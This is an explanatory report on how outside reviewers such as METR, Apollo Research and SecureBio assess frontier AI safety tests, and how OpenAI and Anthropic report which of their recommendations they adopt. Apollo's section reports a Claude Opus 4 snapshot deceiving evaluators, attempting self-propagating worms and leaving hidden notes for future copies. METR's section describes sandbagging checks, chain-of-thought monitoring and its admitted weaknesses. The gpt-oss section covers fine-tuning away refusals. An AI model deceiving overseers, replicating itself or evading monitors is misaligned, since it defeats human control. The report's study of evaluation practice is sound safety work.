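# Outside expert review of AI developers' safety evaluations, and how developers report which recommendations they adopt

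## What outside reviewers do and where their advice goes

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Outside reviewers examine those tests or run their own, then tell the developer what they found and what they would change. The reviewers include METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage; SecureBio, which measures how far models could help with dangerous biology; and government institutes in the United States and Britain. They often see things the public does not, such as unreleased models. It is harder to find out whether their advice changes anything, because the developer decides what to do with it and usually also writes the public account.

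The tests matter because companies have tied decisions to them. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide when a model's capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Under the rule in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the safeguards and may recommend approval, further testing or stronger protection. The company's leadership can accept or reject that recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, added that the committee can hold back a major release while safety concerns remain. In May 2026, the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Everyone in this chain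 works for OpenAI or sits on its board, and they all depend on the test results, so if the tests understate what a model can do, nobody has an obvious reason to ask for more protection.

Developers can easily understate what a model can do. In its system card for GPT-5 (the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards), OpenAI warned that its results were a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability. Testers call bringing out a model's full ability elicitation, and they can't tell from any result whether they have done enough of it. A team that expects a model to fall short of a threshold, and whose employer would like to release it, can stop too early without anyone being dishonest. Results near a threshold also need interpreting. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology while admitting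 that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Another team might have concluded from the same evidence that the model fell below the High threshold.

### Forms of outside review

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company brings in outsiders to protect against "blind spots" and "self-confirmation", and divides this work into three forms.

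In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and draws its own conclusion about a capability. OpenAI reported that Pattern Labs, a security company, gave GPT-5 a set of hacking challenges. The model solved 17 of 18 easy ones, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Such evaluations depend on the access a developer gives. SecureBio found that the ordinary version of GPT-5 refused every prompt in its longer biology tests, so the model's skill could be measured only with a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, even harmful ones. That version performed about as well as the helpful-only version of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI also let several organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering,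 so that they could look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test.

In a methodology review, an outside reviewer criticises how the developer ran and interpreted its own tests, without repeating them. OpenAI chose this form in August 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, arguing that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat such large experiments. That argument is reasonable, but a reviewer who never runs the model can spot a missing experiment or a bad inference and is much less likely to spot a wrong number.

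OpenAI's remaining form of outside review is expert probing. For GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, a panel of specialists tested a helpful-only model on biological scenarios they had devised. They then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, in which testers attack particular safeguards. The scores are personal judgements and hard to reproduce, but a specialist following a realistic workflow may notice things that a fixed list of questions would not reveal.

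A fourth form, not on OpenAI's list, is the review of a risk report, which is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. The reviewer assesses whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reviews of developers' risk assessments separately from evaluations of models. The distinction makes sense because a review can cover a risk that an evaluation leaves out. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it left out the risk that a model might sabotage work inside the laboratory, because a convincing assessment might need much deeper engagement with the developer. METR had recently examined that risk in a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

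These forms of review can produce findings, which state what the reviewer observed, or recommendations, which ask the developer to make a specific change. Pattern Labs' count of solved challenges is a finding, and OpenAI could publish it in full without having to respond. SecureBio had replaced a virology test with a harder version, in which more than one answer can be right, and it recommended that OpenAI report that version. OpenAI did so and noted in the card that it was following SecureBio's advice. The change is minor, but readers can see who recommended it and that OpenAI adopted it.

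### One recommendation from start to finish

Most advice is harder to trace than that. A review has several stages: somebody sets its scope, the developer shares material, the reviewer gives advice, the developer decides what to do and makes a change, somebody checks the change, and somebody tells the public. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes unusually blunt advice from Apollo Research and shows how much of this process can be missing.

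Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of the model, a version saved partway through development, for the ability and inclination to sabotage and deceive. Apollo largely used methods from its earlier research. The review was limited to those risks, and reviewers give no advice on dangers outside their scope, however serious. Testing a snapshot lets reviewers start early enough to influence the outcome, but the developer keeps changing the model while they work, so their results may no longer describe the current version by the time they finish.

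Apollo reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot sometimes doubled down when questioned, and in some runs it tried to write self-propagating worms or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo added that these attempts would probably have failed, and that it did not think the model was capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed. Anthropic could have published these findings without doing anything more, but Apollo also made a recommendation that required a response: "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

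Anthropic accepted most of the findings, which matched its own observations, but disputed how much weight they deserved. It noted that the snapshot had a severe tendency to obey harmful system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), that most of Apollo's tests used prompts telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that some scenarios looked artificial. It still called the increase over its previous model highly concerning. Anthropic's reasons are substantive and readers can assess them, but Apollo had advised against both internal use and public release, and Anthropic's reply does not address internal use.

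The change came in later training, which Anthropic says reduced the obedience problem. Anthropic wrote that this problem explained Apollo's results "largely but not entirely", and it gave no remedy for the other causes.

The check on whether the problem had gone is the weakest part. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. After exploring similar scenarios with its own automated audit tool and by other means, it believed that the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use. It may well have been right, but it had hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment, and it relied on that assessment to conclude that the problem had gone.

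At the last stage, Anthropic did better than it might have by printing Apollo's summary, including the sentence against deployment. By contrast, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits tests by the American and British government institutes with "concrete improvements in our systems", but leaves out what the institutes had asked for and whether OpenAI declined any of it.

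On a narrow reading, Anthropic followed Apollo's advice for the public release, since Apollo objected to one snapshot and Anthropic released a later version. But a reviewer who advises against deployment presumably also wants to see the problem gone before dropping the objection, and Apollo's tests had not shown that. Adoption status records whether a developer adopted a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and according to whom. The fairest entry here is probably "partly adopted, according to the developer".

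### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

Apollo's difficulty was that the model changed after the test. METR had a different problem when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, because it needed some facts that only OpenAI could know.

METR evaluated GPT-5 for three weeks, according to OpenAI's system card. It asked whether the model could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or carry out "rogue replication", which means getting and keeping the resources to run without human control. METR tentatively judged all of these unlikely. It also thought they would stay unlikely through some further development, as long as the next improvement was no bigger than the step from o3 to GPT-5.

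The main measurement was the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's success rate across tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes (confidence interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. GPT-5's result was in line with the long-term trend.

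A model that recognises a test might hold back, however, which would make the curve misleading. METR used an automated monitor to check the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. Human readers did find the model reasoning about being tested, and in one run it correctly named the METR task it had been given. METR conceded that it had used no rigorous countermeasures, so a sufficiently capable model could have fooled it, but thought this would have taken an unlikely jump in ability. OpenAI would have to say whether it had reason to expect such a jump.

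METR therefore asked the company a set of questions, which METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist". The system card summarises the checklist roughly as follows.

| What METR needed to be true | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training had not taught the model to hide information or distort the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning |
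| The model's capacity for sandbagging and sabotage was not a large jump over existing models | The measured abilities fitted the growth in training compute, and OpenAI knew of no particular reason to think the reasoning harder to monitor than METR would assume |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting the core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

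A formal statement of this kind, which a reviewer can rely on publicly, is called an attestation. METR said the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Attestations are useful because an outsider cannot discover from the model alone what its developer rewarded in training, and because a company that makes a specific false statement to an evaluator is more culpable than one that says nothing. But they come from the company being evaluated. When METR repeated the exercise for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it wrote that it had not independently verified the statements and was assuming they were true.

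The exact wording matters too, because "no known evidence" means little if nobody asked the people who would know. METR redacted the wording from its GPT-5 report. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato listed the redactions on METR's behalf, including details and specific language of the checklist, and said that none had affected the conclusions. The summaries show that one assertion changed. In August OpenAI asserted that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve performance, but in November it asserted that it had shared any such technique with METR. The November assertion could be true whether or not OpenAI had found such a technique since August. The November list also had a new item, on whether OpenAI relied on the model for critical safety work inside the company. The practice continued with the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR (2026) received updated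 answers to a later questionnaire. OpenAI had to approve that report before publication.

METR's most far-reaching comment on GPT-5 was about timing. It noted that if it had found significant risks, the best time to act would already have passed when it got access, because dangers such as theft of the model or sabotage inside the company can arise before a public launch. It wanted assessments before or during training, with a margin for further progress. This is close to a recommendation, and following it would change how every developer schedules outside review. OpenAI printed it in the system card as METR's belief but did not respond to it in that passage.

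### System cards before August 2025

With gpt-oss, in August 2025, OpenAI recorded which of its reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for not adopting the others. By then it had been publishing accounts of outside testers for more than two years. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from 2023, describes work with more than 50 outside experts. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation of GPT-4 METR now lists among its own, could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, and OpenAI says in the card that a reliable judgement would need both. OpenAI also recruited forecasters to predict how the manner of release would affect the race between developers. They predicted that delaying release by another six months would reduce acceleration of the race, as would quieter publicity. OpenAI replied that quiet publicity can have limited effect, but on the delay it mentioned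 only the six months it had already spent on safety work. The forecasters made predictions rather than recommendations, which may be why the card does not present them as needing a decision. The card lists no rejected advice in its accounts of the expert testers, the Alignment Research Center or the forecasters. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports more than 100 outside red teamers, and its *GPT-4.5 System Card* gives results from an external red-teaming campaign.

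## OpenAI's gpt-oss review of August 2025

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. When somebody misuses a model on OpenAI's own servers, the company can add a filter or close the account, but it can't recall weights from other people's computers. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing, or train them directly for harm, and that it could not then add further safeguards or revoke access.

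Testing gpt-oss-120b only as released would have missed the danger that an attacker could fine-tune it, by training it further on chosen material. OpenAI therefore asked whether fine-tuning could bring the model to the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. A model that reaches High in biology gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, since an attacker who already has an equally capable model gains little from another.

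### How OpenAI simulated an attacker

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a model of this class from scratch. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, played the attacker using the company's own software for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI calls the exercise malicious or adversarial fine-tuning.

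The team removed most of the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate to nearly zero. They tried to raise its biological skill by training it to search the web while reasoning and giving it questions from public and in-house biology datasets. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver typically breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string, and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. They left out AI self-improvement, the framework's remaining category, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the High level in that category and that a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

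The extra training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the biological gain came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool, and neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, but often failed them because it managed its time badly, used its tools poorly or abandoned promising approaches. After the extra training, it still scored 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges.

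OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 throughout because it had already judged o3 to be below High. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below High too. This shortcut is sensible, but any mistake in the assessment of o3 carries over to gpt-oss.

"Worst case" is also a strong term for the experiment. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training dataset was fairly small and had gaps, that they gave the model only simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous texts OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. It made sense to ask outside reviewers whether the team had tried hard enough.

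### A review instead of a repeat

OpenAI chose a methodology review because few outsiders could have repeated the training. Outsiders could still test the fine-tuned model without having trained it, and SecureBio ran its own benchmarks on the fine-tuned gpt-oss, set it biological design tasks and red-teamed it by hand. However, OpenAI did not ask any outsider to try a more dangerous version of the training, so the reviewers had to rely on OpenAI's documents on that point.

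The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied how AI agents exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and test set-up, and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. An hour is short for an experiment with this many parts, though OpenAI says the whole exchange took several weeks.

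The benchmark results in this material came from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. According to METR (2025), OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the reviewers' recommendations. The reviewers gave their advice while OpenAI could still change the experiment, but they had to base it on another model's results.

The reviewers submitted 22 recommendations and labelled 12 of them high urgency. OpenAI reported that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones and 2 of the other 10. If the reviewers' labels were right, that was a reasonable way to use limited time before a release. METR, which made 17 of the 22 recommendations within limits that OpenAI had set, later published its own count.

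### ProtocolQA and the expert baselines

Several of the recommendations concern one biology test, ProtocolQA. Each question is based on a published protocol (the written procedure for a laboratory experiment) with a serious error inserted. It describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote the questions as multiple choice, and OpenAI turned 108 of them into short-answer questions, which are harder because the model can't pick from a list. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience answered them for comparison.

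Protocol debugging matters because experiments often fail, and a novice with no expert to ask may not know why. METR pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI's argument that o3 was below High, and therefore its argument about gpt-oss, relied heavily on protocol debugging. The results in the card and the paper show the same pattern.

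| Biology test | Expert baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored above it |
| Virology troubleshooting, older version | 40% (average) | All models scored above it |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | All models scored above 63%, none above 80% |
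| ProtocolQA, short answer | 42% (median); 54% | All models scored below both |
| TroubleshootingBench, a new test of protocol debugging | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All models scored below it |

An 80th-percentile baseline is the score that only about the top fifth of experts exceed. For a consensus baseline, OpenAI scores the answer that most experts chose on each question, which tends to give a higher figure because individual mistakes cancel out. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model passes. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile as its indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench, and if it had done the same on the tacit-knowledge test, every model it tested would have passed.

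A reviewer asked OpenAI to specify who its experts were and how it calculated the baselines, and OpenAI lists this recommendation as implemented. The published documents describe the experts' qualifications. But in the card OpenAI calls the 54% figure for ProtocolQA a consensus baseline, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile. These are different calculations, so at least one label is probably wrong. The discrepancy doesn't change the result here, because all models also scored below the 42% median, but it would matter for a model that scored slightly over 50%.

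### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI describes its responses in Appendix 2 of the card. The list of implemented recommendations has ten entries, but OpenAI says it acted on 11, so either one entry covers two recommendations or one is missing. OpenAI doesn't say which reviewer made which recommendation, and it summarizes each change without quoting the recommendation.

The most substantial changes concern protocol debugging. OpenAI added training data resembling ProtocolQA by having o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find the errors. This made the simulated attack stronger in the area where the model was furthest from the experts. Wallace and colleagues report that the model still fell short of the expert baseline after this training. That is better evidence of a real limit than a low score without the training would be. OpenAI counts the extra data under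 two entries in Appendix 2, one on robustness checks and one on training data, so the ten entries are not ten separate changes.

OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench. ProtocolQA uses published protocols, which a model may have seen in training. For the new test, scientists with PhDs instead wrote down procedures they had used in the lab that could not be found online, changing several steps if they had started from a publication. They then introduced errors and described what would go wrong. OpenAI kept 52 protocols with three questions each, and 12 other experts supplied the human baseline. All models fell below the threshold on this test too, which made it less likely that the ProtocolQA result was a quirk of one dataset.

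In a smaller correction, OpenAI reran o3, the model it compared gpt-oss against, on ProtocolQA with a blocklist that stops a model with web access from looking up the original protocols. Without the blocklist, o3 could have scored too high, making gpt-oss look safer by comparison than it was.

Reviewers also asked how performance grows when a model gets more attempts. For biology, Wallace and colleagues had the model answer the tacit-knowledge questions many times and took its most common answer, which brought no improvement. For hacking, they measured the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and fitted the curve

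pass@*k* = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)),

where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt and α allows for attempts that resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent; if it is lower, each retry adds less. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. They thought that number might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter one who was trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

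These plots cover both biology and cybersecurity, so they satisfy the recommendation as OpenAI summarises it. However, they don't cover ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench, where the answer mattered most.

In another cybersecurity experiment, the model proposed several next actions at each step and chose the best one. OpenAI lists this method as an adopted recommendation for stronger scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work. The method brought only minor gains, and none of the extra methods the team tried on the hacking tests added more than four percentage points.

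The entry on refusals helps readers distinguish questions the model couldn't answer from those it declined to answer. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form biology questions because it refused them all. Wallace and colleagues also report results for a version with the refusals removed but no specialist training, so readers can separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of the training. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI checked that the model never refused, so its low score there reflects its ability.

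The virology update is harder to follow. OpenAI says in the card that it replaced an out-of-date test with the latest version, and in Appendix 2 that it ran the final set of 322 questions, but the card's results section still describes the older set of 350. The updated test appears in the paper, where Wallace and colleagues used the 101 questions that need no images, because gpt-oss can't read images. They quote an average expert score of 22%, but that score comes from the original test with images, so it isn't directly comparable. OpenAI did make the change, but anyone who reads only the card will see results from the older test.

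The paper shows fewer signs of the remaining entries. OpenAI says it clarified its assumptions about "low-resource actors", and the paper sets out the attacker's skills and budget, though the budget is seven figures, which is low only by an AI company's standards. OpenAI lists this item as implemented even though it put off further cost estimates. It also says it clarified its criteria for High capability, but Wallace and colleagues only repeat the framework's definition and call the decision "a holistic process", without saying which scores would amount to High. OpenAI's researchers also checked the training settings with colleagues and changed them "when necessary". The paper gives only high-level details of the training, to avoid instructing real attackers, so outsiders can't see what the check changed.

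It is also unclear how much of this OpenAI would have done anyway. OpenAI wrote in November that the feedback led to changes in the final fine-tuning process. But Wallace and colleagues attribute the protocol-error training to their own early experiments, which had shown that debugging was the model's weakest area, and they mention METR and Kang only in the acknowledgements. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had to collect more than 100 protocols, have experts check them and recruit other people to take the test. OpenAI doesn't say whether it began this work before or after the reviewers wrote to it. The tests improved either way, but a recommendation listed as "adopted" may sometimes be for something OpenAI was already doing.

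### The three published rejections

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, credited the company with sharing which recommendations it had and hadn't adopted, but said he didn't always follow its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, 2025). OpenAI explains in a few sentences each why it rejected three high-urgency recommendations, and some of these explanations are better than others.

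One recommendation was to apply best-of-N scaffolding, in which a model produces several answers and a judge, often another model, selects the best, to all the evaluations. OpenAI replied that it had done some scaffolding experiments elsewhere and expected limited gains from rerunning everything. That reply is fair for cybersecurity, because the team had tried a version of the method there and gained little.

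The reply is much weaker for biology. The only comparable experiment in the paper took the most common answer to multiple-choice questions. If a model finds the right answer in two attempts out of ten and repeats the same wrong answer in the other eight, a vote will pick the wrong answer, but a good judge might pick the right one. So the flat result from voting doesn't show that best-of-N would fail. Wallace and colleagues list best-of-N with a model as judge among the methods that "could help boost performance". A model that is poor at debugging protocols might also be a poor judge of the answers, and the gain might well have been small. But OpenAI could have found out by running the method on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench alone, which would have taken far less work than rerunning everything.

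Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the tests that inform the thresholds, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI answered that the test provided a unique safety signal, that removing it would have left a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. An imperfect test is usually better than none. A separate recommendation had led OpenAI to confirm ProtocolQA as a "required component" of the assessment.

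OpenAI's answer doesn't mention that ProtocolQA was one of the main reasons to place the models below High. On most of the other biology tests in the table, models matched or beat at least one expert baseline, so dropping ProtocolQA would have made the release harder to justify. OpenAI therefore had an interest in keeping it. That doesn't make the decision wrong, but it does call for a fuller explanation. OpenAI should at least have said whether a model must beat the experts on ProtocolQA to count as High, or whether "required" means only that OpenAI has to run the test. ProtocolQA was also no longer the only test of its kind once OpenAI had TroubleshootingBench, which it describes as similar but uncontaminated. Rejecting the recommendation probably made little difference to the outcome, because all models fell below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench too.

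The last of the three recommendations concerned attackers who use more than one model. OpenAI's summary of it is terse, but the idea seems to be that an attacker can put each question to a stronger closed model such as o3 and turn to gpt-oss only when the closed model refuses. A tester would apparently measure what gpt-oss adds by scoring the closed model alone, with each refusal counted as zero, then replacing the refusals with gpt-oss's answers and comparing the new score with the first.

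OpenAI replied that closed models don't refuse the questions in most of its biology tests, because the questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. With no refused questions for gpt-oss to answer, the combined score would equal the closed model's own score. This is the best argued of the three replies, and its arithmetic is correct. But OpenAI also effectively concedes that most of the tests can't measure how much gpt-oss would help with requests that closed models do refuse.

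OpenAI named one exception, the long-form questions on creating a biological threat. Closed models do refuse those, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored above the expert baseline on them, so the comparison would have been informative. OpenAI could have run it on that test alone. The result might not have counted against the release, since other open models scored within the margin of error of gpt-oss and could also have supplied answers that closed models refuse to give. The paper partly addresses the reviewer's concern by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as a stand-in for what attackers could get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

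These three are the only high-urgency recommendations that OpenAI did not act on. By its own count, it also did not act on eight lower-urgency ones, and the card gives neither their content nor OpenAI's reasons. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had "provided rationales for those we did not adopt". METR confirms that it received reasons, but the public has them for only 3 of the 11. One line on each of the other eight would have let readers judge whether they were trivial, though lower-urgency advice may deserve less space.

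### The decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High capability threshold in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning with the company's best training methods. OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

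SecureBio's tests gave these conclusions only partial support. On its automated benchmarks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average, though OpenAI reports that across all of SecureBio's work the model remained below o3 in reliability and depth. SecureBio also found that the model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model when the assessment began, which might have suggested that the release would push the frontier forward. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the assessment, and OpenAI settled the question with its own comparison, which found them competitive with gpt-oss.

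Wallace and colleagues note that they had not fine-tuned the rival models, so those models could be more dangerous than their scores suggest. This strengthens their conclusion about gpt-oss, because the rivals looked competitive even without such training. They also warn that a series of open releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could bring the whole field to High without any single release looking like a large step. In August they wrote that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The abstract of the later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* does not mention the decision and describes the net new harm from the release as "limited".

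Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, approved of the expert review and OpenAI's choice of experts, and tentatively supported the release. But in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, he put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect meet the High threshold for such weapons at perhaps 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. If he is right that o3 may meet the threshold, showing that gpt-oss is less capable than o3 doesn't establish that gpt-oss is below High. Greenblatt guessed that the reviewers were mostly happy with the quality of the tests after OpenAI's changes, but he could not tell whether they agreed with its interpretation of the results. OpenAI had published how many of the reviewers' recommendations it followed, but no statement from the reviewers on whether the evidence supported its conclusion.

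## How METR's account of the gpt-oss review differs from OpenAI's

In October 2025, two months after the release of gpt-oss, METR published its own account of the review. It described its six most urgent recommendations and judged how far OpenAI had followed each, counting five as implemented and the sixth as partially addressed. It gave totals for the other 11. METR's account differs from OpenAI's on several points, most importantly on what a model would have to do to count as High.

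METR could check only part of what OpenAI had reported. OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others, and METR then checked the published paper by Wallace and colleagues for its urgent recommendations. METR doesn't mention seeing the new training data or the raw results, so when it calls an urgent recommendation implemented, it means roughly that the paper contains what it asked for. METR can still check more than a reader of OpenAI's card can, because it knows what it asked for.

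### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI gave METR guidelines on which recommendations it would consider. Recommendations had to concern better elicitation of dangerous capabilities or additional evaluations, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines also allowed recommendations on mitigations. METR made one low-priority recommendation of this kind, which OpenAI did not implement.

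A deadline makes sense shortly before a release, since advice that takes six months to follow can't improve a decision due in three weeks. But the limit of 14 business days ruled out the studies that would have most directly answered OpenAI's main question, whether gpt-oss could help a novice create a biological threat. OpenAI's tests approximate this with written questions. Under its Preparedness Framework, its Safety Advisory Group can request laboratory studies by outside parties when it needs deeper evidence. Nobody could plausibly design such a study, recruit novices and run it in 14 business days, so a reviewer who thought one was necessary couldn't recommend it within the guidelines.

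OpenAI adopted half of the 22 recommendations. If all the reviewers kept to these guidelines, each recommendation should have been feasible on its own before the release deadline, though OpenAI may not have had the staff to carry out all 22 at once.

METR said that it made no overall assessment of the model's capabilities and took no position on whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also said that OpenAI had not asked it to consider attackers with more resources than the paper assumes. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might have no bad intentions, but anyone who downloaded its version would get the added skill without doing the training. Wallace and colleagues mention that fine-tuning for harmless purposes could produce dangerous skills as a by-product, but their threat model excludes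 a start-up with a larger budget than their attacker.

METR says its recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. The people who advised on the release could therefore see them, though the public could not.

### Two descriptions of the same changes

The six urgent recommendations in METR's post closely resemble six of the ten entries in OpenAI's list of implemented recommendations, so readers can match those entries to METR. The two organisations agree that OpenAI acted on all six, but they sometimes describe its actions differently.

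One recommendation was to run more checks on ProtocolQA. METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and that OpenAI corrected the problem and reran all the models. In the card, OpenAI mentions only that it reran o3 with a list of blocked websites "to ensure consistency". The correction was presumably right, but OpenAI should have disclosed it, because it would have lowered the models' scores on the test that counted most toward rating them below High.

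METR also recommended training the model on material closer to ProtocolQA. It classed this as an elicitation recommendation, meaning the training should show how capable an attacker could make the model. OpenAI writes that it tested such data "to confirm no harmful uplift". Wallace and colleagues say they built the data to improve the model's debugging, so the phrase is probably just clumsy wording, though it sounds as though OpenAI knew the answer in advance.

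METR's account is less accurate than OpenAI's in one case. METR had asked for plots of how performance grows with more attempts, for both biology and cybersecurity, and it credits OpenAI with providing them for one evaluation. Wallace and colleagues plot this for two, one biology test and the professional hacking challenges. METR counted the recommendation as implemented even though it believed OpenAI had only partly followed it. Its count is useful as a second opinion, but METR did not apply a strict standard.

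METR's post also helps identify who made the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected. OpenAI at least partially addressed all six of METR's urgent items, so if both organisations used the same urgency labels, the rejected ones came from SecureBio or Daniel Kang. One of them was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, whereas METR had asked OpenAI to justify including it. The reviewers apparently disagreed about this test, or at least approached it differently. When reviewers disagree, a developer may have to record a rejection even if it follows the better advice.

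### Reconciling the counts

OpenAI published combined totals for all the reviewers, and METR published totals for its own recommendations. Subtracting METR's totals from OpenAI's should leave the combined totals for SecureBio and Kang.

| | All reviewers, according to OpenAI | METR's own, according to METR | Remainder for SecureBio and Kang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| High urgency | 12 | 6 | 6 |
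| Lower urgency | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| Adopted | 11 | 8, plus 1 partially | 3 or 2 |
| Adopted, high urgency | 9 | 5, plus 1 partially | 4 or 3 |
| Adopted, lower urgency | 2 | 3 | −1 |

These numbers can't all be right if METR and OpenAI counted in the same way, because SecureBio and Kang would then have made five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. The counts of adopted recommendations also conflict, since METR counts three of its own lower-urgency recommendations as implemented and OpenAI reports adopting only two from all the reviewers. A second copy of the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* from the same month has the same totals, so the mismatch is not an error in one version.

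The two accounts differ by only one item in each case, and neither organisation explains why. The organisations could have counted recommendations differently or disagreed about which were urgent, or somebody may have miscounted. An outsider can't tell which without a list of all 22 recommendations.

The number of METR's recommendations that OpenAI adopted is also uncertain. METR writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17. But OpenAI gives no breakdown by reviewer in the card, and the only 9 in its summary of the review is the number of urgent recommendations it adopted from everyone. METR's own table adds up to 8:

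- 5 of 7 on elicitation
- 2 of 6 on additional evaluations
- 0 of 1 on mitigations
- 1 of 3 requests for other information

METR leaves the partially addressed recommendation out of this total. Counting it as adopted, as OpenAI does, would bring the total to 9. METR does not say that this explains the difference.

In its post, METR does not explain why OpenAI's list has 10 entries for 11 adopted recommendations. OpenAI also rejected eight lower-urgency recommendations without giving public reasons. These may all be METR's, since METR counts eight of METR's own lower-urgency recommendations that OpenAI did not implement. But METR doesn't list them or repeat the reasons OpenAI gave it.

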